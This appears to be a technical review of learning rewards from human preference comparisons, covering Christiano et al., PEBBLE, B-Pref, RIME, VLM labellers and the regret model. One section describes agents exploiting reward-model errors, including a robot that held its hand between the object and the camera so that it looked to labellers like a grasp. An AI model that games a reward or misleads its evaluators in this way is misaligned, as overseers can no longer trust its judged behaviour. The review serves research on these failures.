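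### Compared with the earlier systems

Christiano and colleagues describe their questions as very similar to those of Wilson and colleagues, except that the two clips don't have to start from the same state. The method therefore works in environments that nobody can reset at will, but the answers are harder to interpret. If one clip begins with the robot at full speed and the other with it standing still, a contractor may prefer the first even if the robot acts worse in it. In practice, the method worked despite this, even though the contractors knew nothing about the algorithm.

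The labeller also needs less insight into the task. Under Wilson and colleagues' model, someone judging Mountain Car has to know that a good driver first reverses away from the goal. With a reward model, they can prefer any clip in which the car reaches the top and call the rest ties, and the reinforcement learning algorithm can learn that reversing helps. Leike and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of credit assignment from the user to the agent. This approach works only if the agent sometimes reaches the top and the labeller doesn't reward the car for just moving towards it.

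Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, who fitted a utility and then optimised it. The earlier work assumed that the utility was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and it dealt with small discrete problems or robots with four degrees of freedom, whereas the 2017 robots had dozens. Akrour and colleagues also had people compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

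### How the agent finds the reward model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning on a fitted reward searches for behaviour with a high score, so it tends towards any behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Wilson and colleagues' program does not do this search because it copies an inferred target policy, though it may infer the wrong one.

Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the reward model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The behaviour with the highest predicted score will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. A more thorough search makes the overestimate larger because it considers more behaviours.

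The errors are also likely to be larger in situations the clips never showed. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently small average error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error there are realistic sets of training data for which the policy can still be bad. Suppose the states and actions of some bad policy make up 0.5% of the training data. A reward model could give all of them the maximum reward, making the bad policy optimal, and if it were accurate on the rest of the data, its average error would be at most 0.5% of the reward's range. This is a worst case, and Fluri notes in a summary of the paper that deep learning usually does better.

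Ibarz and colleagues observed the problem in Atari games. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than the original ones, as the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. They found no lasting exploitation when the labeller kept answering during training, because clips of the exploit soon came up for comparison and the labeller ranked them low.

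A good final policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is right in general. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, varied how long a simulated running robot trained between rounds of questions. More training improved the robot, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that with more training, the clips showed mostly good running, so the reward model learned little about how a beginner should improve. In a small gridworld, some new agents trained on a single predictor did substantially better than the original ones, but almost as many did substantially worse. With the average of five predictors, none did worse. Averaging can thus be worthwhile even if it doesn't help to choose questions, because the other predictors dilute a false high reward from one of them.

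Continuing to ask for comparisons helps only if the labeller can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a robot that learned to hold its hand between an object and the camera, so it looked to the labellers as if it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The same search can also find solutions better than those the labeller could demonstrate. Leike and colleagues note that loopholes are hard to distinguish from creative solutions, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. They call the exploitation of errors in the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

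### The standard method in 2026

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, call the 2017 design the standard formulation and write that most methods follow it closely, adding only ways to use fewer answers or to improve policy learning. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies the 2017 response model and loss to each user separately. *OPRIDE* (2026) keeps both but predicts the return of a whole trajectory instead of the reward at each step. According to Zhou and Biyik, disagreement within an ensemble is still the most common way to choose questions by uncertainty.

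Later work has sometimes dropped the assumption that 10% of answers are random. Muslimani and colleagues use the formula without it as their baseline and compare it with a loss that levels off when an answer strongly contradicts the reward model. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they fitted a single weight, for progress along the track, to 1,429 pairs of drives labelled by lap time. With the plain loss, the pairs that the model couldn't fit offset the influence of the others, and the weight settled at 0.5. With the new loss it reached 7.0, and the resulting agents lapped in 271 seconds on average instead of 278. The 10% assumption also reduces the influence of such pairs, so it might have narrowed the gap. On three simpler tasks with human answers, the new loss did as well as the plain one or somewhat better, but none of the differences in the main performance measure was statistically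 significant.

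## Testing reward learning with faulty labellers: PEBBLE, B-Pref and later robust methods

Christiano and colleagues used 900 labelled comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) needed only 50 for the same task. In both cases the researchers did the labelling. Each mistake matters more with so few labels, and the same Berkeley group soon built a benchmark, B-Pref, to measure the effect of such mistakes.

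### Explore first, then reuse everything

PEBBLE keeps the 2017 reward model, with its Bradley-Terry loss and three networks, but changes how the agent gathers and uses experience.

1. Before anyone answers a question, the agent explores for 10,000 steps. Its reward in each state is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest state it has visited, so unfamiliar states pay more.
2. The labeller compares a batch of clip pairs, and the program fits the reward model to the answers.
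3. The program recomputes the reward of every stored step with the new reward model.
4. The agent learns from the stored steps and adds new ones until the next batch of questions.

The initial exploration helps because an untrained policy moves at random and visits few states. Clips of its behaviour are hard to judge, and the labeller's answers provide little information. After exploration, the first clips show more varied and coherent movement.

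The later steps depend on PEBBLE's use of soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from any stored step, whichever policy produced it. The 2017 algorithms learned only from the current policy's behaviour and then discarded it. When the reward model changes, the stored states and actions remain valid and only the rewards go out of date. PEBBLE relabels these rewards, so each new answer also changes what the agent learns from all its past behaviour. The agent then improves more between batches, and the labeller sees behaviour worth comparing sooner.

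With 1,400 answers from an error-free program, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than its own reference, an agent trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved PEBBLE's performance greatly, and exploration improved it further. Lee, Smith and Abbeel also taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs by giving 200 answers themselves. An agent trained on the benchmark's handwritten reward had reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

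PEBBLE normally asks about pairs of clips for which the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other is closest to 50%. Volume removal chose questions in much the same way, and under either method two identical clips would be an ideal question. Most of these experiments used an error-free program as the labeller, which answers such questions as easily as any others, so they could not measure how hard these questions are for a person.

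### Six simulated labellers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replace the error-free program with labellers that each have one fault. All of them start from the task's true reward r and score a clip of H steps as

G(A) = Σₜ γ^(H−t) r(sₜ, aₜ)

They then choose with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(A) − G(B))))

The rationality β is the inverse of the noise scale. At β = 0 the labeller picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the higher-scoring option approaches 1.

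| Labeller | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the larger sum of rewards | β → ∞, γ = 1 |
| Random | Chooses by the formula above | β = 1, γ = 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses the perfect answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both sums are below δ | δ varies |
| Tying | Answers "equal" if the sums differ by less than δ | δ varies |
| Short-sighted | Picks the higher G, which favours late steps | β → ∞, γ = 0.9 |

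The threshold δ is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over the length of a clip. If the agent's total reward is 600 over 1,000 steps, δ is 3 for a 50-step clip, and it rises as the agent improves. The short-sighted labeller gives 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of such a clip.

### What each fault costs

Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method did well with labellers who never give a wrong answer, including those who skip or declare ties. Both often did poorly with the random and mistaken labellers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for PEBBLE, averaged over five runs. The first two rows are returns, with a maximum of about 1,000, and the others are success rates.

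| Task | Perfect | Tying | Skipping | Short-sighted | 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Hammering | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% |

The hammering results vary so much between runs that the differences mean little. On four-legged walking, a 10% rate of wrong answers halved the return, while ties and skips seemed to help, as Lee and colleagues had also found. They probably help because a strict answer about a near-tie pushes the two scores apart when they should stay close.

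Short-sightedness is systematic, but it probably does little harm because the bias depends on a step's position in the clip. The program cuts clips at many different points, so most kinds of behaviour sometimes appear near the end, where the labeller gives them full weight.

On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs by the networks' disagreement or by the uncertainty of a single prediction still beat random choice, but choosing pairs to cover many different states did not. When the labeller could answer "equal", uncertain pairs received that answer more often than random pairs but still produced better policies. Lee, Smith and Abbeel had found no gain from active selection on the simpler walking and running tasks.

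Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces an answer of 1 with 0.95, and found that it helped marginally against mistakes. They cite the 2017 system as their precedent, but that system adjusted the prediction instead of the label. When an answer contradicts a predicted lead of 10, adjusting the prediction almost removes the answer's pull on the reward model, while smoothing leaves it at 0.95.

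### Filtering suspect answers

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. For each answer, it computes the loss −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to that answer. The filter treats an answer with a high loss as a probable mistake because it contradicts the model's prediction.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues derive the threshold from a bound. Suppose the loss on every correct answer is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong answer is therefore at least

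−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

With ρ = 0.1, correct answers have losses of at most 0.1 and wrong ones have losses of at least 2.35, so they are easy to separate. The gap closes at ρ = ln 2, or about 0.69, where the reward model may assign a correct answer a probability of only 50%. The bound therefore guarantees separation only if the reward model already ranks every correctly labelled pair in the right order.

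The program can't calculate ρ directly because it has no record of which answers are correct. Instead, it uses the largest loss among the answers it treated as reliable at the last update. It also adds a margin to the threshold based on how widely the losses vary, and this margin shrinks as training proceeds. The program fits the model to answers whose loss is below the threshold. It reverses answers to which the model gives a probability below 1 in 1,000, and leaves out the rest.

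A filter that relies on the reward model needs a reasonable model to start from. RIME therefore trains the reward model during exploration to predict the exploration reward, which also stops the agent from losing its early skills when the questions begin. On a two-legged walking task with 1,000 answers and a 30% error rate, PEBBLE's return was 431. The filter alone raised it to 457, this warm start alone to 483, and both together to 741.

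In the next table, each cell gives PEBBLE's result and then RIME's, with the same number of answers.

| Task | Answers | 10% mistakes | 20% mistakes | 30% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 749, 909 | 490, 806 | 230, 493 |
| Four-legged walking | 2,000 | 292, 484 | 171, 400 | 125, 117 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 93%, 100% | 22%, 92% | 18%, 39% |
| Hammering | 20,000 | 37%, 47% | 20%, 41% | 16%, 2% |

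When 30% of the answers are wrong, the filter no longer helps on two of the four tasks. It does help with twice as many answers. On four-legged walking, for example, RIME then reaches 301 and PEBBLE 165. RIME fails even with 10,000 answers on a running task with 40% mistakes and on two-legged walking with 45%.

The method has to assume that mistakes are a minority and form no pattern, so that the network learns the correct answers before it fits the wrong ones. If most labellers mistake a hovering robot hand for a grasp, the filter will discard the answers of the few who judged it correctly. By the end of the 30% tests, the program kept only answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 38% on two-legged walking and 49% on the button task. On the button task, the model was therefore training almost entirely on answers it already predicted.

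Cheng, Xiong and colleagues also recruited five students with no knowledge of robotics, who each gave 100 answers about backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with the handwritten backflip reward from 2017. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of the disagreement may have been a matter of taste, since the reward's designers had found its backflip less elegant. The students' mistakes may also have fallen mostly on close pairs, where they do less harm than mistakes spread evenly over all pairs.

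### A hundred faulty labellers

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, keep every answer and restrain the reward model instead. One network turns each state and action into a normal distribution over a few hidden variables, and a second turns a sample from that distribution into a reward. The loss is

loss = preference loss + φ × KL(hidden distribution ‖ standard normal)

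The KL divergence is zero when the hidden distribution is exactly standard normal, in which case the distribution carries no information about the state. Distinguishing between two states therefore increases the penalty, and a distinction supported by only a few stray answers doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the increase. Such penalties usually have a small weight, but here φ = 100 worked best. On a running task, raising φ from 1 to 10 to 100 increased the return from about 200 to 400 to nearly 600.

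The program averages several such reward models, weighting each by the exponential of its KL divergence. If three models have divergences of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, the third gets 58% of the weight. The reasoning is that a model that has learned nothing about a state stays close to the standard normal. But a model that has learned something false with high confidence would also get a high weight.

For each task, Xue and colleagues simulated 100 labellers with random combinations of B-Pref's faults, including mistake rates of up to 20%. On two-legged walking, PEBBLE's return fell to about half its level with a perfect labeller, and Xue and colleagues' method recovered almost all of the loss. Their method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with ten labellers, and by a wider margin with 100. However, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues say it needs about 100 times as many answers as their own method.

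The method doesn't need to identify which answers are wrong or who gave them, but it does need the errors to cancel out across labellers. All 100 simulated labellers shared one true reward and were "diverse" only in how they failed to express it, so the experiment didn't test the method on people who want different things.

### Mistakes that depend on what the labeller sees

A person is more likely to confuse two similar clips than two obviously different ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that depend on features of the clips, such as their similarity. The table gives RIME's returns when 30% of the answers are wrong.

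| Where the errors fall | Running | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all pairs | 473 | 363 | 313 |
| On similar trajectories | 381 | 517 | 214 |
| On pairs the reward model scores alike | 182 | 498 | 195 |
| On a mixture of the last two | 295 | 369 | 156 |

Each figure averages five runs that vary widely, but the drop from 473 to 182 is large. The filter's rule explains the drop. If the reward model gives each answer 50%, a wrong answer has a loss of only 0.69, which is below where the thresholds settled in RIME's own tests, so the filter keeps it. In most of the comparisons on all three tasks, at least one method without a filter did better than RIME.

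The test on pairs with similar scores is harsher than ordinary confusion, though, because it reverses every answer in that group, while a person who can't see a difference would still guess right half the time. It also picks the pairs using the learner's current reward model, which no labeller could do.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model takes images and text and outputs text, so it can compare pictures of a robot's progress. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, gives the model two images and a description of the goal, prompts it for an analysis, and then prompts it to judge which image is better. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna on three robot-arm tasks, using 728 comparisons per run.

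| Task | RL-VLM-F | One request per pair | Best ranking method | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 92% | 89% | 89% | 86% |
| Closing a door | 39% | 39% | 54% | 100% |
| Pressing a button | 28% | 38% | 45% | 88% |

In the ranking methods, the model orders three to five images at once, so each request yields three to ten pairs. With five runs per method, Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference, after correction, between fitting whole rankings and splitting them into pairs. On two tasks, the gap to the oracle was much larger than the difference between these methods. To get even these results, they had to choose the camera positions by trial and make the robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in a preliminary test.

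Li and colleagues looked at which comparisons the models get wrong. On balancing a pole, the smallest of three Qwen2.5-VL models erred 46% of the time, mostly on similar images. The agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, where zero is best, while training with the same error rate spread evenly across comparisons gave −2,237. But for the two larger models, which erred 7% and 0.8% of the time, evenly spread errors gave better returns than the models' own errors, though from a single run each. On pushing a ball into a goal, error rates ranged from 30% to 46% and no agent succeeded.

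These errors are closer to those of B-Pref's random labeller, which also errs most on close pairs, than to those of its mistaken labeller, whose error rate is the same for every pair. But the random labeller measures closeness by true reward, whereas a vision-language model can only compare how the images look. Two images can look alike but differ greatly in reward, as when the goal frame nearly hides the ball. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes another source of error. If one image shows better control of the object and the other shows it nearer the goal, the right answer depends on which matters more.

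That paper limits the damage by using the labels only for a shaping bonus added to a true reward for success. The bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The agent still learned the task when every label was reversed, but this protection requires a true reward. *PLARE*, the method in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), trains a policy directly on the model's answers and uses dropout to avoid fitting the wrong ones.

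Vision-language models also often give no answer when a comparison is visually difficult. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects pairs that are informative and easy to tell apart, much as Bıyık and colleagues did for people. It succeeded 88.9% of the time on average, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines, and learned three tasks on a physical robot. Part of the gain may come from its other component, a reward that the vision-language model supplies to guide early exploration.

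Human answers can also be reused on new tasks. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 human answers on each of a few earlier tasks and none on the new one. It matches pairs of clips from the new task to pairs that play a similar role in the old ones, copies the old answers, and gives doubtful matches less weight. Agents trained on the copied answers did as well as or better than agents trained on error-free answers about the new task. The copied answers were also more accurate than those of GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o judging how plausible a movement looks. The approach assumes that people want similar things across tasks, such as efficient movement and a stable grip.

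### What a simulated labeller can show

Because a simulated labeller answers from a known true reward, researchers can repeat an experiment many times, change one fault and measure the result exactly. These experiments showed that wrong answers harm learning far more than missing ones. But relying on a true reward also rules out some human behaviour. Apart from noise, a B-Pref labeller can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also judges every clip by summing the rewards inside it, which matches the assumption about people built into the reward model.

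The mistaken labeller's errors are also independent, so asking the same question several times would correct most of them, but it wouldn't help when a person is misled by a camera angle.

Learning from people may be easier than learning from the simulated labellers in these tests. Evenly spread simulated mistakes affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, but people seldom get obvious pairs wrong. RIME failed at a simulated running task with 10,000 answers, 40% of them wrong, but learned backflips from students who gave only 100 answers each and disagreed with the reference reward almost as often. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a simulated error rate can't predict how a method will do with people who have the same error rate, because the result also depends on which pairs they get wrong.

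## What people compare when they compare clips: the regret model, 2022 to 2026

Like Christiano and colleagues' system, most later reward models score a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people don't judge clips this way. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first car hasn't hit anything yet, so its clip contains no penalty and has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still choose the second clip.

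Partial return ignores how good the situation is at the start and end of a clip. This matters most in tasks where the reward arrives late, such as chess, where every clip that stops before the end of the game contains the same reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this objection to language models that reason in steps. An unfinished line of reasoning has received no reward yet, but people judge it by where they expect it to lead.

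### The regret of a segment

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by regret, which is how much a segment loses compared with acting optimally from its first state. Let V\*(s) be the optimal value of state s, the highest expected return available from there on. If chance plays no part in the environment, then

regret(A) = V\*(first state) − [ sum of rewards in A + V\*(last state) ]

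The bracket is the best total the agent can still achieve once it has acted as the clip shows. Regret is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The response model is Bradley-Terry again, with regret in place of reward and the sign reversed:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

In a gridworld with a single row of squares, a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the optimal value of a square is minus its distance from the goal. Each of the following clips lasts two steps.

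| Clip | Distance at start | Distance at end | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two steps towards the goal | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 |
| B: two steps away from it | 4 | 6 | −2 | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 |
| C: one step away and one back | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 − (−2 − 2) = 2 |

The partial-return model predicts that the labeller is equally likely to pick either clip in each pair. The regret model predicts that they pick A over B with probability 0.98, because A ends much closer to the goal. It predicts that they pick A over C with probability 0.88, because the robot in C could have reached the goal in those two steps but ended on the same square as the robot in A.

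If chance does play a part, a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues therefore replace the result of each action with its expected result:

regret(A) = Σₜ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where Q\*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average then has positive regret even if the ticket wins. A labeller who judges by outcomes would disagree, and the first formula suits that labeller better because it includes luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the question is presented.

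Wilson and colleagues also compare clips with good behaviour, but their model measures how far a clip departs from a target policy, whereas regret measures how much reward the departure loses. A walking robot can be half a stride out of step with the target without losing any reward.

The two models agree if chance plays no part and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore has its simulated labellers compare whole trajectories, on the grounds that partial-return labels for shorter segments don't match human judgements.

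### Which rewards the answers can distinguish

Knox and colleagues call a response model identifiable if, given infinitely many answers about every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, the best-fitting reward function always has the same optimal policies as the true one. They show three ways in which the partial return model fails to meet this definition.

The first is a constant added to every step's reward, which the 2017 system also couldn't detect from equally long clips. If the robot in the row of squares received +1 per step instead of −1, it would do best to avoid the goal forever, but the partial-return model predicts the same answers for both rewards. Under the regret model, the answers can distinguish the two rewards. With +1 per step (and a discount factor below 1, to keep returns finite), clips A and B would both have zero regret, because the robot loses no reward by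 walking two squares in either direction as long as it stays out of the goal. A labeller who consistently picks A therefore rules this reward out.

The second failure occurs when the labeller never makes mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. A labeller who judges by partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third whether the win is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from the rankings whether the risk is worth taking. A labeller who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one when the win is 11, and the safe one to both when it is 9. Partial return provides this information only if the labeller makes mistakes, because their frequency depends on the sizes of the differences in return.

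The third concerns single-step segments, where the discount factor doesn't affect the partial return, so the program can't infer how much the labeller cares about later rewards.

Regret is identifiable because a segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, and no segment can have negative regret. The top-ranked segments are therefore the optimal ones, and they show which actions are optimal in each state. This proof assumes that the labeller answers by regret and that the program can search all reward functions and discount factors. It guarantees recovery of the optimal policies in that environment, but not of the true reward function.

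### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van moving around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50. Each move costs 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Nothing in the task is random. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Knox and colleagues excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

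The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate what each model predicted for each pair of clips. They fitted only the noise scale and tested the predictions on answers they had held back.

| Response model | Average loss on held-back answers | Equivalent probability for the answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

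Regret predicts the choices better, but neither model predicts them well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, Knox and colleagues also found that people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Partial return can't explain this. The designers had made the best route hard to work out from most squares, so participants often couldn't have known the optimal values exactly, but regret still did better.

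Knox and colleagues then fitted a reward function under each model and computed the optimal policy for that function. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. They had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial return model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than random driving. The regret model also did better at every number of answers in 100 random grids, where each model learned from simulated labellers who followed that model exactly.

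Fitting the regret model takes more work, because each change to the reward function also changes the optimal values. The program approximates these values with a fixed set of policies. It calculates in advance how much of each feature, such as coins or brick squares, each policy would collect from each state. For any set of reward weights, a policy's value from a state is then the weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value among the policies estimates the optimal value. This works only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it doesn't extend directly to the neural reward models of 2017.

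### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, the success of reward models based on partial return needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, explain it with the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so the regret model becomes

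P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ A\* over A − Σ A\* over B)))

The 2017 formula has the same form, with r̂ in place of A\*, so if people answer by regret, the network fitted as a reward model estimates the optimal advantage.

Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because an agent can collect at most zero from any state and reaches zero only by always taking a best action. It may also make learning easier. In the row of squares, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so the agent finds out at once whether a step was good. In simulations, agents learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

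The danger comes from the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined. Suppose the fitted advantages are all 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so each trip back and forth earns 1. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards will walk back and forth forever instead of entering the goal. If the advantages are too low, every loop loses reward, and the agent will try to end the task even when it should keep going. An agent that takes the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state avoids both problems, because adding a constant doesn't change which action ranks highest.

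Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the fitted function in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and their hypothesis, based on whether the best loop gained or lost reward, correctly predicted which way did better in 73 of them. The problem shrinks if some clips continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, because comparisons with these clips help determine the constant. In the experiments, including such clips moved the highest fitted value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

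Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to language models. Many systems train on single replies and ignore how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Ignoring those effects is hard to justify if the fitted function is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage, which already includes later consequences.

### Training a policy without a reward model

If comparisons reveal which actions are best, a program may not need a reward model at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, fit the policy directly. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus for varied actions, with a temperature α that sets its size. If values include this bonus, the optimal policy satisfies

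A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

so the probability of an action reveals its advantage. Substituting this into the regret model, and leaving out the discount factor, gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [ Σ log π(a | s) over A − Σ log π(a | s) over B ]))

The program adjusts the policy to make the observed answers as likely as possible. For example, with α = 1 and two-step clips, if the policy gives each action in A a probability of 0.8 and each action in B 0.5, the odds in favour of A are 0.64 to 0.25, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.72. An answer for A leads the program to make the actions in A more probable and those in B less probable.

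The undetermined constant disappears because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers that follow the regret model, the method finds the optimal policy. With limited data, a policy can fit the answers well and still favour actions that appear in no clip. To prevent this, Hejna and colleagues give the rejected segment less weight, as An and colleagues do. Direct Preference Optimization, a method for language models, is the special case in which each segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state.

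Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The clips came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled them by regret, using a trained expert's values. When the policy received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers, the new method beat earlier ones, including one that fits a reward model and then optimises it, on five of the six tasks. With camera images and only one comparison for every two segments, it did about as well as the reward-model method, but took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and trained 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

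On four walking and hopping datasets with 100 or 500 human answers each, the new method beat the reward-model method on three but scored 48 to its 72 on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suggest that those answers didn't follow regret because they came from one person applying rules planned in advance.

### When labellers don't know the best policy

To judge regret accurately, a labeller must know what the best policy would achieve, and Assmus and colleagues object that the labeller may not know this. As with Wilson and colleagues' model, a labeller who prefers the wrong clip in Mountain Car misleads the program, because the regret model counts the answer as evidence that pushing uphill is the better decision.

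In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) respond by including the labeller's beliefs in the model. The labeller scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus whatever they expect, rightly or wrongly, to follow its last state. Marklund and Van Roy show that a program can still infer the labeller's goals, whatever those beliefs are. This is possible because the labeller expects the same future after any two clips that end in the same state, so their choice between them depends only on the rewards inside the clips. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula. The model does not include the value of the first state, so clips A and C from the row of squares tie again.

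Another response is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of moving labellers towards the partial return or regret model, mostly in the delivery game. They showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, trained people to calculate one of the two, or reworded the question. The first test had about 40 people in each group, and the other two had 9 or 10 in each.

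| Intervention | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then the same game | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | Small but significant | Not significant |

To encourage regret, the reworded question asked which path "reflects better decision-making". For partial return, it asked which had "better immediate outcomes".

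Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for improvement. In the new game, regret fitted the answers of people with no such training better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in it. This supports the 2022 finding, although it again comes from a small grid whose rewards the participants had learned.

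A closer fit to the assumed model didn't always lead to better policies. In the original game, training people in regret produced near-optimal driving more often, but training them in partial return produced comparatively poor results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor results to partial return's identifiability problems, which remain even when labellers follow the model closely. The training also doesn't fully answer the objection, because it teaches people to calculate regret from optimal values, and in a complicated task they would still have to find those values.

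### Judging a clip by the current policy

Assmus and colleagues' method, SP3O (2026), assumes that the labeller adds the rewards in a clip to a rough estimate of what the policy they are watching would earn afterwards. This requires less knowledge, because the labeller can base the estimate on the behaviour they see, without knowing the best possible policy.

SP3O has no reward model. It shows each pair of clips to several labellers and turns the share who prefer the first clip into a difference in return by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula, so a 73% share means a difference of about 1. It then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, in proportion to this difference, and limits how far each update can move the policy.

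In a short clip, most of the score comes from the labeller's guess about what happens after the clip ends, so mistakes in that guess matter more than they do in a longer clip. But labellers can judge fewer long clips in the same viewing time. On a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the viewing time available.

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O against three other methods that have no reward model but compare whole trajectories. In each of three simulated movement tasks, at least one of SP3O's three clip lengths gave the best result when the task was longest. But the simulated labellers scored what followed a clip by what had happened in the rest of the trajectory, which a person wouldn't know. The method also needs many answers. A run of 100 updates would need roughly 4.5 million, with 50 answers per pair, 50-step clips and tasks of 1,000 steps.

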